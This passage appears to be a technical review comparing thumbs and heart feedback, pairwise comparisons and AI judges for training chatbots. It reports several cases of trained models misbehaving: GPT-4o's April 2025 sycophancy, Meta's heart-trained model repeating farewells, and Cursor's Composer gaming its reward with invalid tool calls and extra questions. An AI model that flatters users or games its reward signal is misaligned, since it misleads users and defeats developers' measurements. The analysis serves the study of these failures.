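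Errors that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons and flipped labels to reward shorter answers. Once 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method, GAPO, held up best. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change in the model would reverse. Even so, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered GAPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-7B from 35.7% to 27.8%.

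Some systematic errors do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons, which record how strongly people prefer a response. Randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%, while systematic shifts in the grades left it between 80.8% and 84.6% at every level tested. A shift can change the recorded strength of a preference without changing which response wins. With thumbs labels, a small change in standards turns a thumbs up into a thumbs down if the response is near the threshold.

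### Experiments that vary the quality gap

*SeaPO* (2025) is one of the few studies that train both DPO and KTO on pairs of varying clarity. In its original data, the rejected response was chosen at random from the leftover answers, so both responses in a pair could be correct. On these pairs, DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO improved modestly. When the researchers inserted errors into the rejected responses, DPO gained almost 4 points, and KTO did better still. KTO therefore did better than DPO on unclear pairs, but a wider quality gap helped both methods. As in the earlier experiments, the labels didn't come from people judging single answers.

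In simulations with small neural networks from *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models also chose worse responses as the training comparisons became more ambiguous.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a few clear pairs could replace many pairs of mixed clarity. They trained a small model on 30% of the human comparisons in Anthropic's data, had it label the rest, and kept only the 30% of those labels it was most confident about. That left about a fifth of all the pairs for training the larger model.

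Each trained model's score was how often a separate reward model preferred its answers to those of the fine-tuned model it started from. Across two larger models and three versions of the dataset, training on the confident subset averaged 68.5%, compared with 68.0% for training on every human label. The confident subset did better in some cases and worse in others, and each result came from a single run. The experiment also replaced people's labels with the small model's, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clarity.

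Still, discarding most of the pairs did surprisingly little harm, given that Fisher information is highest for evenly matched pairs. In practice, evenly matched pairs may be less useful than that calculation implies, because the answers are nearly alike or the judge has missed the difference between them.

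## What happened when user reactions trained deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments described so far made their binary labels from comparisons, ratings or software tests. A few companies have instead trained models on their own users' reactions and published the results. Their accounts reveal problems that random noise can't explain, because the labels also depend on who reacts and when in a conversation they do so.

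### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that Meta's researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people would come back. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are only correlations, since people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

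Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. Meta raised that share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. If the 100,000 examples with hearts were all distinct, collecting them took about 100 million messages. A chatbot that sends 10,000 messages a day would need 27 years to send that many, so these cheap labels are plentiful only for companies with very many users.

The other 900,000 examples are responses without a heart, which count as negative labels. Most users who leave no heart haven't rejected the response, so a missing heart is weaker evidence of a bad answer than a thumbs down.

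Meta used these examples to train a reward model that predicts how likely a response is to get a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, and hearts cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing. Some of that accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the response.

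The researchers separately tested whether a reward model can learn from single labels to rank responses to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate on new pairs than one trained on full comparisons, and the gap shrank as training went on. This is encouraging, but the labels again came from split comparisons and lacked the quirks of real clicks.

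Before training a chatbot on the heart reward model, Meta checked whether its scores could predict live user behavior. Meta averaged the scores on 10,000 prompts for each of ten earlier chatbots and compared the averages with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those chatbots. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten chatbots, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. The reward model therefore predicts hearts well, though this doesn't show that hearts measure quality.

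### More hearts, lower helpfulness

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both learned from annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart reward, so the test shows the effect of adding user reactions to comparisons.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
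|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, relative to no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, each version answered about a million prompts and received roughly 1,000 to 1,280 hearts. Meta's 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 37% for the 28% gain and from under 1% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. Both intervals treat every message as independent, but Meta assigned users rather than individual messages to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The true intervals are therefore wider, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

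Meta describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the score comes from a comparison-trained reward model and its zero point is arbitrary. The drop of 0.25 points is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.25 lower than another loses to it 56% of the time, so the drop is noticeable but not severe.

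Training on hearts may not explain all of the drop in helpfulness. Adding a third reward reduces the influence of the other two, and the researchers say some tradeoff seems unavoidable with a constant optimization budget. A fourth version with some harmless extra reward would have shown how much helpfulness falls just from adding a reward.

The farewells are easier to trace to the hearts, because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. After training, the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

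Yet farewells can explain only a little of the 28% gain. If 2.1% of messages changed from average ones to farewells that were twice as likely to get a heart, the heart rate would rise by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

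The heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to offset those low scores.

### Comparisons first at CharacterFlywheel

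Another Meta team gave user reactions a much smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, but its main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two responses and chose the more engaging one.

The researchers did build models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up correlated highly with the annotator-based reward and favored the same versions of the chatbot. But they found four biases that made such predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

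- Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on those clicks favored long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score well by recognizing the use.
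- The reward model relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest response.

Pairwise comparisons largely avoid these problems because both responses appear at the same point in the same conversation, and because the annotator has to answer, whereas a user can ignore the button. But an annotator may still pick the more flattering of two responses.

Version 12 of the chatbot lowered the depth of engagement by 2.9% and left its breadth almost unchanged. The version before it had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5% over the previous model. Before version 12 was released, one reward model had scored its responses higher than the old model's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the reward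 model could not score reliably. They now treat win rates above 65% as a warning.

They cite version 12 as one reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence against thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback in particular. The win rates that revealed the problem came from models of annotators' preferences, so a reward learned from comparisons also no longer matched what users wanted.

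The team still used user signals for one purpose, to help choose responses for fine-tuning. For each prompt, it generated several responses, ranked them and fine-tuned the chatbot on the best one if its score was high enough. Predictions of a thumbs up and of a continued conversation served as extra scores in the ranking. This method optimizes less strongly for those signals than reinforcement learning does, because the chatbot learns only from the best of a few existing responses and isn't repeatedly pushed towards higher predictions.

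### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said this signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it also said user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

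The update that added the thumbs reward also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, the thumbs reward did harm partly because of its weight relative to everything else. OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

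OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later newspaper investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) make the firmer claim that OpenAI's internal review traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

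Their article also contains evidence that something else contributed. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was among those that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the behavior of a model released in March. But OpenAI says in its shorter account that it already used thumbs feedback to shape its models' behavior, so the history is not entirely clear.

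Sycophancy can also appear before any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages in the training of SmolLM3, a small open model. On a set of open-ended questions, the model validated the user 80.9% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers and 75.6% after preference training. The share of responses that accepted the user's framing rose from 91.3% to 94.7%.

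User feedback influenced both the training of the GPT-4o update and the decision to launch it. OpenAI let a small share of users try the new model and found that they seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The same preference for agreeable answers could therefore have affected both the reward and the test meant to catch a bad reward.

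Comparisons from users might not have helped, because users who enjoy flattery in the moment can reward it in either format. OpenAI says it normally collects side-by-side preferences in such tests, along with thumbs ratings and usage data. The specialists who objected had spent time talking to the model and had a written standard for how it should behave.

### Who clicks, and when

Users decide whether to react to a response and, if they do, which thumbs button to press. Thumbs labels fairly measure satisfaction only if the response doesn't affect the first decision in a way that distorts the second.

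Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people a warm closing answer and another 100,000 a useful clarifying question, and 80% of each group are satisfied. Satisfied people click thumbs up 1% of the time after the closing answer but only 0.5% of the time after the question, because they are still waiting for their answer. Dissatisfied people click thumbs down 1% of the time in both groups. These numbers are invented, but Nie and colleagues observed this pattern.

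| | Satisfied | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval among clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing answer | 80,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Clarifying question | 80,000 | 400 | 200 | 67% |

In the logistic model, this gap in approval corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69 between two responses that people like equally. Collecting clicks from ten times as many users wouldn't change the gap. Treating silence as the negative label, as Meta did with hearts, wouldn't help either, because the closing answer would still get twice as many positive labels per message.

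The timing of a rating also matters, because users may rate an answer before its consequences appear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to let Claude make their value judgements and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

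Approval was well below average, however, when the transcript showed that a user had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgement in a way that didn't fit their values. These users often expressed regret. Approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Thumbs ratings can capture regret only if users discover the problem before they rate the response.

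This study can't show that users preferred the harmful responses to better ones. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who hand their decisions to a chatbot may simply be more inclined to approve of it.

The mix of people who click can also change over time. Conversations with these risks became more common in the thumbs data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible reason is that models improved and made fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people clicked to complain and other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of the data. If so, a developer who compares approval rates from different years would be comparing different groups of users.

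### Learning from what users do next

A developer can rely less on volunteered ratings by observing what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Cursor turns users' responses to the model into rewards, trains the model on them and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

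In live tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gave no confidence intervals. Neither measure requires a rating button, and code that stays in a project is a better sign of what a programmer wants than a heart reaction is of what a chatbot user needs. Each cycle still used billions of tokens of interaction, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal was noisy enough to need large batches.

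Missing labels also caused a problem in Composer's training. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples.

Another flaw in the reward led Composer to ask more clarifying questions and make fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. Part of it depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. In CharacterFlywheel, user reactions had discouraged clarifying questions, so a developer can't assume that a bias found in one product will have the same direction in another.

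### Why more clicks can't remove a bias

The advantage of user reactions is volume, and there is a simple limit on what volume can do. If an estimate has a systematic error b, and each label adds random error with variance v, then the average squared error from n labels is

Squared error = b² + v/n

Collecting more labels reduces the variance but not the bias. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one style of response is than another, and thumbs ratings overstate the difference by 0.1 in reward. That bias is small, enough to make one of two equally good responses appear to win 52.5% of comparisons. Its square is 0.01, so the squared error from thumbs ratings stays above 0.01 no matter how many the developer collects.

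If comparisons have no systematic error and a variance of 4 per label, the value derived earlier for evenly matched responses, then 400 of them give a squared error of 4/400 = 0.01. No number of biased thumbs can get the error that low. The table shows how many thumbs it takes to match smaller sets of comparisons. One column assumes thumbs have the same variance as comparisons, and the other assumes a variance of 16, from the earlier logistic estimate in which four thumbs were worth one comparison.

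| Unbiased comparisons | Squared error | Thumbs needed if variance is 4 | Thumbs needed if variance is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 133 | 533 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 300 | 0.013 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 390 | 0.0103 | 15,600 | 62,400 |
| 400 | 0.010 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

With a bias, the break-even ratio depends on how many comparisons the developer has. In the column with equal variances, a comparison is worth 1.3 thumbs when the developer has 100 comparisons, 4 when it has 300 and 40 when it has 390. Thumbs are therefore most competitive when the developer needs only a rough answer.

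The limit, v/b², also falls quickly as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.2, 100 unbiased comparisons are enough to beat any number of thumbs. With the bias of 0.69 from the clarifying-question example, the formula gives about nine, though it is rough for such small samples. Keeping the bias below 0.1 in that example would require the ratio between the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users to differ by no more than about 10% between the two kinds of response.

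These figures apply to one quantity, such as the value of a warmer tone. A reward model has to learn many quantities, and users' clicks may be nearly unbiased for some of them. If a chatbot answers in the wrong language, satisfied and dissatisfied users probably agree that this is a defect, and a large number of thumbs ratings will reveal it at low cost. A developer can also try to reduce the bias by weighting examples by their prompts, as the 2024 version of BCO does. This corrects for differences between topics, but not for users' tendency to leave feedback on farewells.

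### Annotators have biases too

The calculation assumed that comparisons have no systematic error, but real comparisons do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* argues that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what the product's users want. If the aim is to please users, hearts have an advantage over annotators' choices because they come from the users themselves.

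If comparisons have a bias c, they can be more accurate than unlimited thumbs ratings only when c is smaller than b, the bias in the thumbs ratings. The number of comparisons required also rises from v/b² to v/(b² − c²). When b is 0.1, a comparison bias of 0.05 raises the requirement from 400 to 533, and a bias of 0.08 raises it to 1,111. If the comparison bias exceeds 0.1, enough thumbs ratings will always be more accurate.

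No company has published measurements of both biases on the same scale, but the annotators' bias isn't always small. In CharacterFlywheel, the comparison-trained reward model favored English replies to Hindi prompts, and the team had to collect extra comparisons to correct it. When emoji use surged around version 12, the team changed its annotation guidelines and data mix. It also filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer those features.

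Comparisons can also teach sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if annotators reward responses that match a user's premise, a reward model learns that agreement is good. The paper proves that stronger optimization then increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Sharma and colleagues found a milder problem in a standard preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, picking the responses it scored highest did little to reduce the rate of such answers, though it didn't raise the rate much either. The thumbs data had suggested a stronger preference for them.

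Annotators also disagree about what is engaging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each response pair and trained reward models on their judgments. The models that scored one response at a time predicted a randomly chosen annotator's pick about 60% of the time, and about 71% when all three annotators agreed.

Still, a developer has more control over annotators than over users. It can't tell millions of users to stop rewarding chatbots for saying goodbye, but it can rewrite annotators' instructions, commission comparisons on a known weakness such as Hindi, and require an answer for every pair.

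That control costs money each time the chatbot changes, because developers have to pay annotators for new comparisons, while users supply new clicks with every release. A CharacterFlywheel reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on September's data, but only 57.2% on October's and 55.8% on November's. Adding October's comparisons to its training raised its accuracy on October's data to 72.1%.

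## Fixed budgets, mixed labels and AI judges

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more than one kind of label, and so has to decide how much to spend on each. AI judges complicate that decision because they have made comparisons nearly as cheap as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks.

### Dividing a budget between outcomes and preferences

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, solve one version of this problem. Two AI models have already guessed the right answer for every item, at no cost. The developer can pay a person to say which guess is closer to the truth, or pay more for the truth itself, which also settles which guess is closer. If a preference costs 1 and a true outcome costs ρ, a budget of B allows

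ρ × (number of true outcomes) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ B

The "labels" in the paper's title are these true outcomes, such as the result of a full investigation into a social media post. These labels carry far more information than a thumbs up, so the results don't show how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings a developer should buy.

The goal is to estimate a quantity, such as an average or a regression slope, with as little variance as possible. Dong and colleagues prove that if true outcomes contain information that preferences lack, some true outcomes are necessary. Preferences alone can show which of two guesses is closer to the truth, but not how far off either one is.

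They also prove that the best plan includes some preferences if

ρ > (information a true outcome adds) / (information a preference adds)

where both amounts are measured relative to what the free AI guesses already provide. If a preference adds a fifth as much information as a true outcome, the developer should buy some preferences whenever a true outcome costs more than five times as much.

The benefit can still be small. Suppose a true outcome costs 20 times as much as a preference and the developer picks items at random from a large pool. With the same one-fifth ratio, the paper's variance formula implies that the best plan has only about 6% less variance than buying true outcomes alone. The reduction is 13% at a price ratio of 100 and can't exceed 20% at any price ratio.

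Dong and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. For the requests, they estimated how hedges such as "maybe" relate to politeness, using two AI models to predict the scores. Buying a mix of labels gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true outcomes, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should.

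In the politeness experiment, however, the researchers computed each preference from the human score instead of having anyone compare two guesses, so the preferences contained no errors of their own. They also planned the purchases using 1,000 fully scored requests, which they did not charge to the budget. At a price ratio of 100, those requests would have cost half as much as scoring all 2,000 requests in the main stage.

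The theory also requires that the cheaper label can be computed from the more expensive one, but with thumbs and comparisons, neither can be computed from the other.

### More effort per comparison, or more comparisons

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* examines the trade-off between the number of comparisons and the effort spent on each. A model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs that response with one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

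As N increases, the learned reward gap between good and bad responses grows roughly in proportion, so small estimation errors are less likely to reverse a ranking. But the winners increasingly come from the very top of the range, so the data contain few pairs of middling responses. The paper therefore recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful.

In simulations, a larger N worked better when there were few pairs, but N = 2 did as well or better once there were at least 8,192. On prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. On those prompts, a smaller N eventually matched larger ones but never beat them.

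The UltraFeedback result shows a saving in labels, but not necessarily in work. Choosing the best of 16 responses 2,048 times means reading 32,768 responses, twice as many as in 8,192 ordinary comparisons. A knockout tournament would take 15 comparisons per prompt, or 30,720 in total. The paper says it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, which would be 4 here, but that is the number of rounds. Picking the best of 16 saves work only if it takes less than four times as much work as an ordinary comparison. That is plausible for images, which people can scan quickly, but not for long answers. The experiment also doesn't show how often people would pick the wrong winner, because a reward model made all the choices.

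A developer can also get more from the same number of comparisons by changing which responses the judge sees. It helps to include responses whose quality lies between those the reward model must tell apart. In the paper's safety test, adding low-scoring responses to the pool raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

### Combining the formats

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to both ratings and comparisons. The model treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the neutral level, and learns that level from the data. For thumbs, the neutral level is the approval threshold described earlier, and it is the same for everybody.

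In the simulations with a fixed budget, buying both ratings and comparisons gave more accurate results than buying either alone only when the order of the top items mattered most and the developer could direct comparisons to the leading candidates. Ratings can cheaply rule out weak items, but the best items may all get the highest rating, and comparisons can then separate them. The simulations don't cover cases where strict and lenient users rate different items.

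*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected both formats from 599 annotators. They saw pairs of actions that an AI agent might take for a user, such as sending a message. They marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and chose the better of the two. Pairs of annotators agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels and 78.1% of the preferences. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.56 for the labels and 0.61 for the preferences.

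Tamber and colleagues trained small reward models on the leak labels and preferences together. These models correctly predicted people's preferences for 77% to 83% of new pairs, compared with 43% to 52% before training. They didn't report a reward model trained on only one format, so we don't know how much each contributed. The HelpSteer2 result is better evidence that mixing helps, because training on ratings and then comparisons beat training on either alone.

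Another design would use thumbs to find the prompts where a chatbot fails and comparisons to rank responses to those prompts. None of the studies discussed here tests it, although Nie and colleagues also used different signals for different purposes in CharacterFlywheel. Its main advantage is that biased thumbs couldn't distort the annotators' rankings, although they could send annotators to the wrong topics. However, annotators would never see flattery that users approve of, so a developer should also collect some comparisons on randomly chosen prompts.

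### AI judges and the price gap

The usual argument for thumbs assumes that comparisons require paid people. An AI judge can supply either format for very little money.

- In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents.
- *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that three people would cost 60 cents to check one AI-written explanation, while GPT-6 Astra costs 1.7 cents.
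- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at 10 to 70 cents.
- In *JudgmentBench* (2026), expert lawyers supplied 3,069 scores and comparisons, with an estimated value of $48,500, or about $16 each.

An AI judge's cost depends mainly on how much text it processes, so comparing two responses should cost one to two times as much as judging one. Some AI judges favor whichever response comes first, so Tamber and colleagues had their judge score each pair in both orders, which would raise the cost to between two and four times that of judging one response. A comparison may still cost only a few cents, close to the 2 cents assumed earlier for storing and filtering a user's click.

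AI judges can also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was a particular kind of violation, compared with 88.9% agreement between the annotators themselves.

However, an AI judge can agree with people most of the time and still make systematic errors. In the visual persuasion study, the AI judge disagreed with the human majority 42 times, and 33 of those times it rejected an explanation that the majority had accepted. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with people on 30 pairs of responses. Four of the judges chose the response with headings, bullets and bold text more often than people did.

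Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have a correlation of c are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 32 is worth about 3.1 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is worth more than about 3.3.

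A developer can instead ask people to judge only the comparisons where they help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that decides which comparisons to send to people and which to an AI model. Its developers tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several responses, but they did not test it for training a policy.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

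Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human comparisons to correct a large set of AI ones. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have judged. For DPO, the corrected loss is

(loss with AI labels, large set) − (loss with AI labels, small set − loss with human labels, small set)

The second bracket estimates how much the AI judge distorts the loss. Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 70% of the large set, and in the small set it does so 15 percentage points more often than people do. The corrected figure is then 55%. The method also reweights the small set if its responses differ from those in the large one.

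Xia and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term shrinks as AI labels are added. Another term, which more AI labels can't reduce, depends on the rate at which the AI judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels. Keeping that term at a given value therefore takes a quarter as many human labels with a judge that disagrees on 10% of pairs as with one that disagrees on 40%.

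They tested the method with AI judges they had deliberately biased, for example towards longer summaries. The table shows how often the trained models' summaries beat the reference summaries. The remaining labels came from the biased judge.

| Share of accurate labels | Ordinary DPO | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
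| 100% | 81.6% | – |

With 10% accurate labels, the corrected method did about as well as ordinary DPO did with 30%. But the "accurate" labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the summaries, so the test doesn't show how well the method recovers people's preferences. When a different AI model judged the summaries, the gain with 5% accurate labels nearly disappeared.

The main results also don't include a model trained only on the accurate labels, so they don't show that the AI labels were worth using. AI labels can make an estimate less precise, even with the correction. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often one style of response beats another, and the true rate is about half. With n human comparisons alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/n. With the correction and unlimited AI labels, the variance is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people divided by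 n, if the judge errs equally often in both directions. The correction therefore saves human labels only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. At 87% agreement, the developer needs about half as many human labels. At 63%, the rate for the biased summary judge, the developer would need about 48% more than without the AI labels. Giving the AI labels less weight would avoid that increase.

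Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that AI verdicts on single answers often don't reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy. They used AI judges to estimate how many exam questions other models had answered correctly, then calculated how many human labels it would take to correct for the judges' errors. On MMLU-Pro, a text exam, using an AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge and a tested model. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it didn't reduce the number for any pairing.

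An AI judge can be accurate but of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but relying on it would have required four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right nearly as often. High approval rates cause the same problem for thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback.

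Developers may also buy too few expensive labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) combined 1,000 scores from a cheap AI judge with 50 from one that cost about 16 times as much. The 50 expensive scores accounted for about 44% of the cost but about 90% of the remaining uncertainty. Under the paper's rule, those two shares should be equal, so more of the money should have gone to the expensive judge.

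### One budget worked through

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to estimate how much better one style of response is than another. The prices and errors here are assumptions, and the variances are the ones used earlier:

- Human comparisons cost $1, have a variance of 4 per label and have no systematic error.
- Users' thumbs cost 2 cents and have a variance of 16.
- AI comparisons cost 2 cents and have a variance of 4.

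The developer knows the typical size b of the cheap labels' systematic error but not its direction. It makes one estimate from the cheap labels and another from the human comparisons, then averages them, giving more weight to the estimate with the smaller expected squared error. The best number of cheap labels is

(√(v_cheap × v_human × price ratio) − v_cheap) / b²

where v is the variance per label and the price ratio is 50. The rest of the money goes to human comparisons. If the budget can't cover that many cheap labels, all of it should go to them.

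| Systematic error (b) | Best split, thumbs and human comparisons | Typical error | Best split, AI and human comparisons | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $1,000 and $0 | 0.027 | $1,000 and $0 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | $81 and $919 | 0.058 | $49 and $951 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | $9 and $991 | 0.063 | $5 and $995 | 0.062 |

Spending the whole budget on human comparisons would give a typical error of 0.063. Spending it all on thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels would cut the typical error by more than half if the systematic error is low, but raise it to 0.30 if the systematic error is high. With high systematic error, even the best mix barely improves on human comparisons alone. AI comparisons do better than thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels mainly when the systematic error is low.

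The formula for the number of cheap labels doesn't include the budget, so once the developer has bought that many, every additional dollar should go to human comparisons. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language model evaluations, where its method moved from cheap sources to more accurate, expensive ones as the budget grew.

The value of b is hard to know because measuring a systematic error to within 0.05 would take about 1,600 human comparisons, more than this budget can buy. The developer would have to estimate the error's typical size from earlier projects in which people judged the same styles of response.
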